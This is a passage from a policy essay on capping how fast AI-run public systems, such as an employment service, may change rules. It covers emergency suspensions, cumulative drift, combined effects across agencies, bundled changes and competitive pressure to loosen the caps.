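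A long emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Many of these declarations provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, and presidents ended others, such as those over Nicaragua and South Africa, after five or six years. But a yearly deadline is a weak limit if the person who holds the power can extend it with a signature. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote. Johnson argues in *Permanent Emergency* that emergency powers last mainly because of how constitutions are designed, and less because politicians lack will or judges lack courage.

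Emergency powers may not even help during the crisis. Research on natural disasters, reported by the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2020), found that declaring a state of emergency was associated with more deaths, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This doesn't prove the declarations caused deaths, since governments may be more likely to declare an emergency when they are already coping badly.

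For the employment service, a reasonable rule would let the minister suspend the cap for 14 days and let only parliament extend the suspension, for up to 60 days at a time. The minister could not declare the same emergency again without parliament's consent, which would prevent the repeated reissuing that Brazil banned in 2001. The suspension would apply to changes in support, but not to changes in sanctions or the system's goal, and when it ended the last reviewed rules would return. If parliament failed to vote in time, a useful emergency payment could lapse, so people already receiving it should keep it for another month.

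### How caps fail

Even a cumulative cap can let small steps add up to a large change, because each review resets the starting point. If the cap allows a change of four weeks between reviews, and reviews happen every six months, the subsidy threshold could fall from 26 weeks to 10 in two years. Reviewers would have approved four modest changes without deciding whether to cut the wait by more than half. Every two years, they could compare the current rule with the one from two years before and ask whether they would approve the whole change at once. This would take extra time and let opponents reopen decisions that employers relied on.

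Several systems can also change policy quickly together, even if each stays within its own cap. Suppose the employment service, the housing agency and the tax office each have a system that may lower a household's income by up to 2% a quarter. A family that depends on all three could lose 6% in a quarter and about 22% in a year. A shared limit on the total loss per household would prevent this, but the agencies would have to pool their data on each family, which many people would find intrusive. Whichever agency acted first could also use up the limit on a trivial change.

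Caps delay repairs as well as improvements, and a right to return to the old rule doesn't always solve this. If a good new rule accidentally excludes people without a fixed address, going back would take its benefits away from everyone else. The service could exempt repairs from the cap, but a ministry in a hurry would soon label other changes as repairs. The exemption should cover only changes that make a rule do what reviewers have already approved. Repairs also need testing, since Deloitte found that repeated changes to Australia's sanctions software had harmed jobseekers in unexpected ways.

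If a ministry responds to a frequency cap by bundling its changes, reviewers can easily miss something important. The Australian change from "must" to "may" was a small part of a large bill, and the agency that ran the payments was consulted on it in the month before the bill reached parliament. The agency asked what removing "must" would mean and said a meeting to discuss it was "critically important". The department replied that it didn't intend to change any processes, and the agency seems to have raised no further concerns. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the speed of the consultation had made it harder for both the department and the agency to examine the change.

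One remedy is to let reviewers accept or reject each part of a package separately. Most American states have a related rule that limits a bill to a single subject. But some changes work only together. If reviewers approved a rule sending more jobseekers on courses but rejected the extra places, jobseekers would end up on a waiting list.

Finally, competition may push a government to loosen or drop its cap. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect that some countries will remain permissive even if others require safeguards on AI models. They also warn that institutions may face pressure to hand decisions to AI if it seems more efficient. By extension, if a neighbouring country adjusted its hiring subsidies every week and attracted employers, a government with a six-month cap might feel forced to loosen it.

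Countries could agree on a minimum review period, but negotiating one would be slow, and a period that suited one country's courts and parliament might not suit another's. A government could also let its AI system adopt rules more quickly if they had already worked in a neighbouring country. The government would then benefit from its neighbour's experiments without taking the same risks, although a training course that gets people hired in one labour market may not help them in another.

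Competitive pressure to loosen a cap should also vary with the policy. An employer can open a warehouse across the border, but few jobseekers can move there for a better reminder or a milder sanction. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken caps on policies that matter to companies that can move. A government that loosens those caps to compete doesn't need to loosen the cap on sanctions as well.
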